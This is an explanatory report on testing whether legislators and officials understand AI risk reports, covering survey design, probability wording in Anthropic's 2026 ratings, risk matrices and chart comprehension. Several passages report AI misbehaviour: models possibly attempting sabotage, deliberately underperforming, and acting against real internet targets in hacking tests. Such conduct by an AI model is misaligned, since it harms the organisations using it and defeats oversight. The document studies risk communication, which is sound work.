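Fischer and colleagues' climate group got 41% right on a confusing graph and 76% on a clearer one. For a difference that large, *p̄* is 0.585, the two terms in the square brackets are 1.366 and 0.547, and *n* is 1.913² ÷ 0.35², or about 30. Smaller improvements need many more people:

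| Share correct with each version | People per group | Invitations if 49% take part | Invitations if 11% take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% and 76% | 30 | 120 | 550 |
| 50% and 75% | 58 | 240 | 1,050 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 380 | 1,700 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 1,460 | 6,500 |

The last row requires 712 people, more than the 650 members of the House of Commons. Recruiting them at the congressional survey's 5% response rate would take about 13,700 invitations, and that survey covered only 8,485 staff. The first row is optimistic because it compares two different graphs with different questions, and rewriting a single passage will probably have a smaller effect.

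Testing both versions on each person would make the last row more achievable. If 15% of readers do better with the rewrite and 5% do worse, the standard sample-size calculation for paired answers gives about 155 people in total, assuming that reading one version doesn't affect a person's answers on the other.

A survey that only estimates how many people understand a report needs a different calculation. If 41% of 110 respondents answer correctly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 110), or about 9 points, so the range is 32% to 50%. This margin accounts only for random sampling error. The congressional survey reported a margin of 4.5 points even though 95% of staff had not replied. If the people who reply to a test about AI are more interested in AI than their colleagues, the true percentage could lie well outside the margin.

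### When interviews serve better

Because few legislators are available, 15 to 20 interviews are usually a better way than a survey to find out what confuses readers. Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues held 20 one-hour interviews for *Showing climate messages in IPCC graphs*, which tested three graphs. They heard nothing new about one graph after the eighth interview, another after the ninth and the third after the fifteenth.

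As few as 15 interviews can be enough to reveal a common mistake. If 20% of readers would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 people makes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. If only 5% of readers would make it, the chance that at least one of 20 people does is 64%.

Interviews are unsuitable for estimating how common a mistake is. If six of 15 legislators misread a passage, the share in the whole legislature could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%. But an editor does not need that figure to decide to fix the passage. A survey is worthwhile when someone needs to know how common a misunderstanding is or whether a costly rewrite worked.

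### Analysing and reporting the results

The tester should choose one main question, or one total score, and publish the choice before collecting any answers. Someone who tests six unrelated questions at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose 12 of 30 people answer correctly with the original and 21 of 30 with the rewrite. The improvement is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 54. The rewrite probably helps, but this result doesn't justify promising a 30-point gain. Significant differences in small studies also tend to be overestimates. With 30 people per group and about 65% correct overall, a difference has to reach about 24 points to count as significant. If the true improvement is 10 points, any significant improvement in such a study will be at least twice the true size. A study this small would also usually miss a 10-point improvement,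 so a non-significant result doesn't show that the rewrite failed to help.

The published account should state how many people were invited, how many started and how many finished, separately for legislators, staff and civil servants. It should also include both texts, the questions and the number of people who chose each answer option.

### Embarrassment, party and money

Legislators have good reason to fear a test, because the press can mock them for poor results. After the coin survey of 101 MPs, Guido Fawkes' *Nearly Half of MPs Still Can't Do Basic Maths* (2022) called nearly half of the Commons "functionally innumerate" and joked that the Conservatives' weaker grasp of numbers explained rising taxes. The same year, 11-year-olds supervised some MPs as they took an exam meant for primary school pupils, and NDTV reported that the MPs had done far worse than children.

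The difference between the parties was mostly noise. Masters put correct answers at 50% for Conservatives and 53% for Labour. In the 2011 survey, the gap was large and in the other direction. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, 47% of Conservative MPs and 77% of Labour MPs answered incorrectly. With 50 MPs from each party, a gap in scores would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Researchers running a small study should not publish scores by party, and should say so in the invitation.

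Party affiliation can bias answers as well as headlines. Members who oppose regulation may choose the most reassuring option, and those who support it may choose the most alarming. This is another reason to ask members what the company concluded rather than whether it was right.

Deleting names is not enough to keep participants anonymous, because a description such as "a Liberal Democrat on the science committee" may fit only one person. Payment can also identify participants, since UK MPs have to declare the surveys they take, how long each took and what they earned. The BBC's *MPs earn up to £350 an hour for taking surveys* used those declarations to identify 123 MPs who had together earned more than £116,000 from 1,040 surveys since the 2019 election, or about £112 a survey. The declarations do not reveal anyone's answers, but in a small study they could reveal who took part.

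The BBC also found that many of the surveys, and the companies paying for them, are never made public. The invitation to a comprehension test should name its funder. An AI developer would like to show that its report is clear, while a campaign group such as ControlAI might prefer to show that legislators are badly informed. Either could reasonably fund the test if an independent researcher writes the final questions and is free to publish any result. The funder should never see individual answers, because a company that knew which committee members had misunderstood its risk report would have a considerable advantage in lobbying them.

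### A protocol for a small study

This study would test whether aides and civil servants better understand the five-page section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report when it is written more plainly. It is small enough for a university team to run in a few months.

1. **Interview 15 people for an hour each.** Include five legislators, which may take about 20 invitations, along with five aides and five civil servants. Ask them to think aloud as they read the original. Use their mistakes to improve the rewrite and to write the wrong options.
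2. **Publish the plan.** Get ethics approval and name the funder. Make the main question what a score of 0.613 means when the rule-out threshold is 0.6.
3. **Recruit 60 new people, no more than one per office.** Send a letter from a senior academic and follow up by phone. Expect to approach about 220 people if 27% agree, or 550 if 11% do.
4. **Pair and randomise.** Match people by job and technical background. In each pair, let a computer decide who reads the original and who reads the rewrite.
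5. **Supervise a 45-minute session, in person or by video.** Ask three background questions, then allow up to 15 minutes for reading. Leave the document open for three multiple-choice questions, each with a confidence rating, and one short note proposing a question for a hearing. Do not allow chatbots, and do not watch people's answers.
6. **Mark the notes blind.** Two people should mark each note without knowing which version its writer read.
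7. **Analyse the main question first.** Give the share correct in each group, the difference and its 95% interval. Label everything else exploratory. A study of this size can reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as from 41% to 76%.
8. **Send everyone the correct answers after the last session.** Participants talk to each other, so earlier feedback could spoil the test. Then delete the names and publish the results without a breakdown by party.

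## What readers take "low risk" and "likely" to mean

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging the organisations that use them as "very low but not negligible". In August it rated much the same danger, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, as "low". A legislator who compares the two ratings will see that the risk went up, but she cannot tell from Anthropic's wording by how much.

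### The wording of Anthropic's ratings

Neither the ratings table in the February Risk Report nor the overall assessment of sabotage gives a probability or a time period. "Very low" could describe the next six months or the whole time the model is in use. Anthropic repeated the August rating in its September system card for Mythos 5.1, again with no number or time period. The same card gives the model's general capability as 161.98 on an index, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.20 to 169.00. A capability score like this can be calculated from benchmark results, but there is no comparable data on catastrophes. Even so, Anthropic had promised in February, on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, that Risk Reports would "quantify risk".

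The size of the harm is only slightly clearer. In a footnote, Anthropic gave the example of sabotage that raises the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe" by 50% or more in relative terms. The footnote gives no starting likelihood, so this could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 0.002% to 0.003%. In another footnote, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, not to any legal definition. That threshold is far higher than the one in California's SB 53, so a legislator who knows the statute could wrongly think Anthropic is also ruling out much smaller disasters.

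The rating changed in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Where the rating appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April | Update for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 25 June | Correction to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | "Very low" in the summary, replacing "low" |
| 24 July | Opus 5 card, referring to Fable 5 | Very low |
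| 14 August | Risk Report | Low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 card | Low |

In April the risk rose, but the main words of the rating stayed the same. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also changed what the rating covered. The February rating included innocent mistakes that a model makes in high-stakes situations, while the April rating excluded "honest mistakes" and replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes". Excluding honest mistakes should lower the rating and the lower threshold for harm should raise it, so the two verbal ratings are hard to compare.

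The June correction shows how little readers can learn from the labels. Anthropic had written "low" in the card's executive summary and "very low" in the body. Someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the problem, because nothing else in it depended on which word was right. The February report also uses the labels loosely. It rates three of the four dangers "very low", with or without a qualifier, in its table, but describes the risks as "low" for all four in the verdict underneath. A reader who remembered only that verdict would see no change in August.

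In the September card, Anthropic explained that it had raised the rating in August because recent cybersecurity incidents made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) correctly attributed the change to the incidents but left out the uncertainty. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and called the new rating a "precautionary bump".

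A company can reasonably raise its risk estimate because of uncertainty. Suppose it is 90% sure that its safety argument is sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it is not. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. If the company's confidence falls to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 0.31%, nearly three times as high, even though nobody has found a new way for the model to cause harm. But a policymaker needs to know whether the estimate rose because the company became less certain or because the model became more dangerous. More investigation might reduce the uncertainty, whereas a more dangerous model needs better safeguards.

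Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions and leaned towards "medium" himself. He also noted that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the total could not be "very low".

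Ratings can also turn out to have been wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The same fault stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. Anthropic found no sign of serious misuse in the transcripts it had kept, but decided that the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons should have been "low" instead of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as the most serious matter in the August report, although most coverage led with misalignment. The ratings for both risks had changed by one word, so the wording did not help reporters decide which change mattered more.

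### Two officials and one phrase

Suppose two officials read that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". One takes this to mean 1% a year and the other 0.01%. If the catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, the first official expects an average loss of £10 billion a year and the second £100 million. A safeguard that costs £1 billion a year and halves the risk would save £5 billion a year by the first official's estimate and £50 million by the second's, so only the first would think it worth the money. They could disagree about the safeguard without realising that they had read "very low" differently.

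Leaving out the time period adds to the confusion. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, so an official who reads "1%" as the risk for the whole decade will think the risk is about a tenth of what an official who reads it as a yearly figure thinks it is.

SiliconANGLE filled in such a gap when it reported that Anthropic had given its models a "very low" chance of causing this kind of harm. The article also described the category as covering smaller hazards, so a reader would think the harm both unlikely and modest. But Anthropic had rated the risk, a word that can combine the chance of a harm with its size. In February it had also rated the potential impact of sabotage almost as high as that of the gravest dangers on its list.

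Ambiguity also compounds when an argument has several steps. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was "plausible" that Opus 4.6 would occasionally attempt serious sabotage in unusual contexts, and "somewhat unlikely" that those contexts would coincide with its best opportunities for sabotage. A reader who takes these as 5% and 10% gets a combined chance of 0.5%. One who takes them as 50% and 40% gets 20%, which is 40 times as high. Anthropic was more specific elsewhere in the same chapter, where it wrote that deliberate underperformance by the model would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time a particular experiment takes. "Unlikely" is still vague, but the reader knows what size of effect it refers to.

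### Experiments on probability words

Intelligence agencies found that readers interpret probability phrases differently long before AI companies did. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, the probabilities they gave ranged from 20% to 80%.

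The IPCC tried to prevent this by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested these definitions on 223 volunteers, who read sentences from the 2007 assessment and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant to convey. Their estimates differed significantly from the official meanings, even among those who had the definitions in front of them.

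The larger test, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages. People read sentences containing four of the IPCC's terms. One group could consult the table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought their readings closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. It also narrowed the differences between languages, which matters for documents that governments read in translation, such as the International AI Safety Report. The pattern was much the same in every sample.

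In a later experiment, readers were more likely to interpret probability terms as intended when the numbers appeared beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, assigned 924 people to one of four formats, using terms that American intelligence agencies have defined. Readings matched the official ranges 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time when the range followed each term in brackets. Putting the definitions one click away, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, produced no substantial improvement. A glossary at the back of a 186-page report would probably do no better.

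*Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers produced better agreement between senders and receivers than words did, but adding words to the numbers brought no further gain. Mandel and Irwin concluded that the case for the combined format was weak and that organisations could publish the numbers alone. A company that insists on keeping its labels loses little by adding figures, though the benefit comes from the figures.

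It is also unclear whether these studies measure only comprehension. Budescu and colleagues found in American samples that people's interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Some participants may have reported their own opinion of the forecast instead of what they thought the forecasters meant. A test of AI risk words should ask explicitly what the writers meant, so that it doesn't measure agreement instead of comprehension.

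The direction of the error may also be different for AI. People reading about climate took "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended. If officials do the same with "very low", they will overestimate the risk Anthropic meant. But the climate participants were mostly members of the public, and the terms they interpreted covered the whole range from 0 to 100%. Nobody appears to have asked legislators what number they attach to "very low" in an AI risk report.

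### Official scales

Governments have written several scales of their own. British intelligence analysts use a probability yardstick, and American analysts follow a directive known as ICD 203. The scales give similar words quite different meanings:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
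| Lowest term | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–5% |

The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its bands so that analysts do not waste time arguing over whether a chance is 19% or 21%. Intelligence assessments and climate reports define terms such as "likely" differently, so officials who read both have to switch definitions, and company risk reports do not define these terms.

Adopting one of these scales would not settle the argument between the two officials above, because both 1% and 0.01% count as a "remote chance" on the UK yardstick and as "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's terms. The scales are meant for events that analysts expect to see fairly often, and they group the lowest probabilities into one category. For a catastrophe, a policymaker mostly needs to know whether the chance is closer to one in 100 or one in 10,000.

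The UK's National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, comes closer to what readers need because it gives a probability, a period and a size, all of which are missing from Anthropic's ratings. Its five likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%. These are probabilities over two years for malicious acts and five years for other events. The register also defines its levels of impact, for example by the number of deaths.

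Intelligence agencies and the IPCC also separate likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a 50% estimate for an election in a country she barely knows. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

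Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether its risk ratings include uncertainty. In February it rated the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which states the uncertainty separately from the risk level. In August it expressed its growing uncertainty about misalignment by raising the rating itself. A reader who assumed that both rows of the table followed the same convention would misread one of them.

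METR (2026) did better in its review of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A policymaker can see from this what the judgement is based on, and that she should be more cautious about the same rating for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

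### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, often coloured from green to red. Officials like matrices because they can show dozens of dangers on a page. A risk's position on the grid can mislead readers because the bands are usually numbered 1 to 5, as if the steps between them were equal. On the National Risk Register's scale, a risk in band 4 is 25 times as likely as one in band 2, although the band number is only twice as high.

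*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) compared risk matrices of different designs with each other and with plain text, in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix was not always better than text. People understood a matrix better when its labels increased by multiples, as the underlying quantities did. There was weaker evidence that it also helped to make the cells larger towards the high end and to print the details of each band on the axes instead of in a separate key.

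Whichever matrix design people saw, when asked how to deal with a risk they preferred reducing its impact to reducing its likelihood. Understanding a chart better does not necessarily change a decision. A related problem is that people can misread climate graphs and still be confident in their reading.

Risk matrices do worse in mathematical analysis than in the experiments. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also put very different dangers in the same cell, which is a serious drawback for frontier AI. The top impact band in the National Risk Register starts at 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 20 million are in the same row. Anthropic's four dangers would probably all be in the corner for highest impact and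 lowest likelihood. A minister would learn more from a short table that gives a range, a period and a size of harm for each danger.

### The objection to numbers

People who describe risk in words usually say that nobody has the data for numbers. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands have failed, but no AI model has yet caused a global catastrophe. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" partly because, in other fields, a safety case implies rigorous methods backed by decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have.

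Anthropic's August report breaks the danger into parts and treats each as the product of the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because he knows of no way to measure the quantities. Anthropic describes them with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which cannot be multiplied.

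This is a good objection to publishing a figure such as 0.037%, but a much weaker one to publishing a range. An author who writes "very low" has some idea whether 5% would surprise her, and if it would, readers should know. Anthropic evidently has such ideas, since it notes in a footnote to the February report that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size. A published range of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would look embarrassingly wide, but it would honestly reflect what the company knows and show the official who had assumed 1% that this was too high.

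Precise probabilities can carry information even about one-off events. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the coarse categories that verbal scales use, and the forecasts became less accurate. But those forecasts were about questions that were soon resolved, so the result is weaker support for putting numbers on a catastrophe that may never happen.

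*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments on national security professionals to test a second worry, that numbers will make policymakers reckless. Professionals who received numerical assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when they had to make the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. That is a reason to train the people who write risk reports and to have more than one of them make each estimate.

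Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which the loss of trust was small and came mostly from describing the uncertainty in words.

A company that does not want to give its own estimate can report forecasts from named groups. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 2.13% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 12% among AI experts. These forecasts are now old and do not cover any particular model. But a legislator who sees both figures learns that informed people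 disagree by a factor of nearly six, which she could not learn from the word "low".

The International AI Safety Report 2026 mostly avoids ratings. It describes the evidence for each risk, the gaps in that evidence and where experts disagree, including on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. It also sets out several possible courses for AI progress up to 2030, from a slowdown to rapid acceleration, without choosing one. This suits a document whose contributors hold very different views, because a single verdict would hide them. But it gives a minister who can fund only one programme little help in ranking the dangers. Stating how many experts hold each view, and what kind of experts they are, would help her without forcing the contributors to agree.

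### Checking the risk words in a draft

A developer or government office could check a draft in about a week and would spend most of that time on the interviews in step 6.

1. **List the words.** Search for "low", "likely", "unlikely", "plausible", "possible", "may", "could", "negligible" and "significant". For each one that carries a judgement about risk, write down the event, the period, the size of harm and whose actions count. Fill any blank in the text itself.
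2. **Ask the authors separately.** Each should write down the lowest and highest probability that they would accept for the word. If one author's range is 1% to 5% and another's is 0.001% to 0.01%, they have agreed on a word and not on a finding, and they need to talk before anyone else reads the draft.
3. **Print the range beside the word every time it matters.** Use a scale that goes up in multiples of ten at the low end, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Do not rely on a glossary.
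4. **Put confidence in its own sentence.** Name the evidence it rests on and one finding that would change it.
5. **Check the logic.** No total should be lower than one of its parts, and the summary should use the same words as the body. If a rating differs from the last edition, state whether the likelihood, the evidence, the scope or the definition changed.
6. **Try it on about 15 readers from the intended audience.** Ask, "What chance do you think the authors had in mind, of what, and over what period?" Let them choose from one in ten down to one in a million, with an option for "I can't tell". If some choose one in 100 and others one in 10,000, rewrite the sentence and try it on new readers.

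## Testing charts and tables on their intended readers

Many policymakers look at a report's charts before they decide what else to read. In interviews for *Improving figures for climate change communications* (2024), by Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues, 12 of 20 policymakers and practitioners said they did this with IPCC reports. A misleading chart may therefore reach people who never read the paragraph that would correct it. Most of the evidence on how officials read charts comes from climate science.

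### An upside-down graph

Fischer and colleagues tested two graphs from the health chapter of a 2014 IPCC report. Their main sample was 110 people from 54 countries, of whom 67 worked for ministries, environmental protection agencies and other governmental bodies, and 43 for non-governmental organisations. A second sample was 33 junior diplomats at the German foreign office.

The clearer graph showed how much climate change could harm health in several ways, and how much of that harm adaptation could prevent. Larger values meant more harm. Participants had to say where harm could be reduced most in a world 4°C warmer. The correct answer was undernutrition.

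The confusing graph was a world map with a small bar chart for each region. It covered days so hot that they came only once in 20 years in the late 20th century. The bars showed the average number of years between such days by the middle of this century, so shorter bars meant more frequent extreme heat. Participants had to say which of four regions would have these days most often. The answer was Central America and Mexico, which had the shortest bars.

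| | Clearer graph | Confusing graph |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers who answered correctly | 76% | 41% |
| Junior diplomats who answered correctly | 85% | 46% |
| Share correct among decision-makers who were 100% certain | about 80% | 50% |
| Correlation between decision-makers' confidence and accuracy | 0.22 | 0.06 |

On the confusing graph, 59 of the 143 participants chose North Europe as the region where extreme heat would be most frequent. It had the tallest bars, but extreme heat would be least frequent there. About 60 chose the correct region, and about 24 chose one of the other two. The 24 participants from environmental protection agencies were also asked where extreme heat would be least frequent. Most of those who had chosen North Europe now chose Central America and Mexico, so they had consistently read the graph in reverse.

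Participants also rated their certainty after each answer. Van den Broek (2020), in *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics*, reports that they were about equally confident with both graphs. On the clearer graph, only people who were 100% certain were overconfident, and only slightly, while on the confusing one, people who were 75% or 100% certain were badly overconfident. The diplomats may have been better at judging their own answers (their correlation on the confusing graph was 0.31), but 33 people are too few to be sure.

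People who felt more confident in their answers were also more satisfied with the graphs. A developer who asks readers whether a chart is clear could therefore get good ratings even if many of them misread it.

The 35-point gap in the decision-makers' scores cannot be attributed to the upside-down bars alone. Fischer and colleagues based each score on a single question, and everyone saw the clearer graph first. The confusing graph also held more information, had an uneven scale and lacked a clear axis label. Its question was harder too, at 36 words including "according to scenario A2 (red bar)". The wrong answers are better evidence of the bars' effect than the gap, because about 70% of the mistaken readers chose the same region, which would not have happened if the graph were merely difficult. The 11% of invited people who completed the main survey were probably better informed than the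 rest, so misreading may be more common than these figures suggest.

Fischer and colleagues did not test a corrected graph. Such a graph could show the number of extreme days per 20 years instead of the wait between them. A two-year wait would become a bar of height 10 and a 20-year wait a bar of height 1, so taller bars would mean more heat. Showing each version to a random half of the readers would isolate the effect of this reversal.

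### Taking a choice for an error

A graph can also mislead people who read every line and axis correctly. *The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) describes interviews with 43 people about a well-known graph from the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers. The interviewees included Swiss members of parliament, government administrators, journalists, designers, academics and three climate scientists.

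The graph showed projected temperatures for this century under three scenarios, each drawn as a coloured line. The scenarios differed in their assumptions about how societies develop and how much they emit. A shaded band around each line showed how much the climate models' projections varied for that scenario. The gaps between the lines therefore depended largely on human choices, while the width of each band depended largely on the limits of scientific knowledge.

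None of the 40 people who were not climate scientists could clearly tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart. Some thought each coloured line was a different model, so they blamed the models for the whole spread. One Swiss MP thought it would be "impossible to model the climate with any level of accuracy". A legislator who reads the graph this way may decide to wait for better science, although much of the spread depends on what legislators do.

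These readers did well on mechanical tasks such as reading a temperature off the axis, averaging 0.76 out of 1, but the whole sample averaged 0.29 on understanding the graph. If McMahon and colleagues had asked only "What temperature does the green line reach?", the graph would have seemed successful.

Grey bars beside the graph gave the experts' overall range for each scenario. All the decision-makers and communication experts wanted to remove them, but the climate scientists thought they were highly relevant to policy. Testing how well readers understand the graph with and without the bars might settle this disagreement, but asking which version they prefer will not.

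McMahon and colleagues interviewed a convenience sample of volunteers, so their results do not show how common the mistake is among policymakers. They recommended testing variations of the graph but did not do so in this study. If someone drew the International AI Safety Report's possible courses for AI progress as diverging lines, readers could easily make the same mistake and take the spread as proof that nobody can measure what today's models do.

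### What the IPCC changed

IPCC authors often know that their figures are hard to read. Harold, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 of them for *Communication of IPCC visuals*, nearly all of whom had worked on the 2013 summary of climate science. Most said they had kept figures complex to make them accurate and complete. All 18 described the main audience as technical analysts in government, a narrower group than the "policymakers" in the summary's title.

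Harold and colleagues also tried a computer measure called subband entropy, which rises as an image becomes more cluttered and less predictable from one part to the next. They asked 38 students to rank the summary's ten figures from easiest to hardest. The computer's ranking correlated at 0.40 with the students' rankings, compared with 0.45 for the authors' guesses about students. For the seven figures without maps, the computer's correlation was 0.62. One map had the highest clutter score, but students gave it a median rank of 4 out of 10.

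Like a readability formula, this measure is a quick way to find figures that need attention, but it predicts how hard a figure looks, not whether people understand it. Turning Fischer and colleagues' bars the right way up would probably barely change the score. Looking easy can even be a warning sign. The figure the authors chose as most important, which related carbon dioxide emissions to temperature, seemed easier to students than the authors expected, and Harold and colleagues suspect that the students were judging it by its appearance.

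The IPCC has since involved designers and cognitive scientists in drawing its figures. *Co-designing engaging and accessible data visualisations* (Morelli, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for the special reports on 1.5°C of warming and on land. For each figure, the team first agreed on its "intent", a short, plain sentence stating what the figure should achieve. They checked every proposed change against that sentence to keep reviewers from adding so much detail that it obscured the point. A figure typically went through two or three rounds of design and feedback.

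More than 500 people took part in the evaluation, including IPCC delegates, other policymakers, researchers and staff of non-governmental organisations. After reviewers commented on a crowded figure about future emissions, the team split it into one part that showed the general pattern of emissions and another that compared four illustrative pathways. Notes printed on a figure helped to explain it but made it harder for delegates to reuse in their own presentations.

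Morelli and colleagues judged that the figures improved, but they published no comprehension scores from before and after the changes. They had little time, and the IPCC keeps its drafts confidential, which limited whom they could ask. An AI developer would have the same confidentiality problem with results for an unreleased model. It could test the chart with invented numbers instead, because readers who misunderstand an axis will probably do so whatever the data.

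In 2021, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested three draft figures for the IPCC's next report on cutting emissions. Half of the 20 people they interviewed used climate science often and half only occasionally, but both groups had similar complaints. The median rating for each figure was 3 on a scale from 1 (not at all easy to understand) to 5 (very easy). Adding the caption raised two of the medians to 4 and left the third at 3.

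One figure's error bars covered the middle 50% of results in some places and the middle 90% in others. Fourteen people said the bars confused them, but only two noticed the inconsistency before they saw the caption. Sixteen people wanted labels for the inner and outer rings of a pie chart in another figure. One participant objected to measuring emissions in gigatonnes, arguing that a president would not understand the unit but would understand the goal of staying under 2°C. Some people who rated a figure as fairly easy still interpreted it in different ways.

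The IPCC's authors redrew the emissions figure and dropped the other two from the summary. They showed fewer scenarios and moved the details for 2030 and 2050 out of the main graph. They also replaced the title, which had only named the variables, with one that stated the finding that countries' pledges before the 2021 climate summit would make warming likely to exceed 1.5°C. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did not test the new figure on policymakers and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that it is easier to understand.

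A figure title that states the finding is probably a good idea, but it is riskier in a company's risk report because the developer would be writing the title for its own results, whereas delegates from many governments approve each IPCC figure. The tester should include a question that readers can answer only from the data, to check that they have not just copied the title.

### Three AI charts from 2026

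Nobody appears to have tested how policymakers read the charts in frontier AI reports. The charts below are real, but the likely misreadings and proposed fixes are untested predictions. A tester could check them in about 15 interviews before using the questions in a larger study.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots models by release date and by the length of software task they can handle, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The main figure for each model is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

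The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. GPT-4's time is 8 times GPT-3.5's, and Opus 4.6's is 4 times GPT-5's, so the first gap is one and a half times as tall on the chart, although it represents three and a half minutes and the second represents nine hours. Readers used to ordinary scales will probably take a straight line to mean that models gain the same number of hours each year.

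*Test question:* The straight line on this chart passes through 1 hour and, 14 months later, 4 hours. If the line continues, what will it reach after another 14 months?

- A. 5 hours
- B. 7 hours
- C. 8 hours
- D. 16 hours

*Key:* D, because the time is multiplied by four again. The likely wrong answer is B, which adds another three hours.

METR could write "each step up is twice as long" beside the axis and print the time next to several models. An ordinary scale would remove this problem, but it would flatten the early models against the bottom of the chart and make the rise among the latest ones look sudden. Adding a small ordinary-scale version beside the main chart might help, though two charts take longer to read.

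The 50% success rate is also easy to miss. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg republished the chart with a correct note about the 50% rate, but then described it as showing the length of work that AI can complete "reliably". In January, METR (2026) published a list of limitations by one of the chart's main authors, who noted that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The author also had to explain that the figure does not measure how long a model can work alone.

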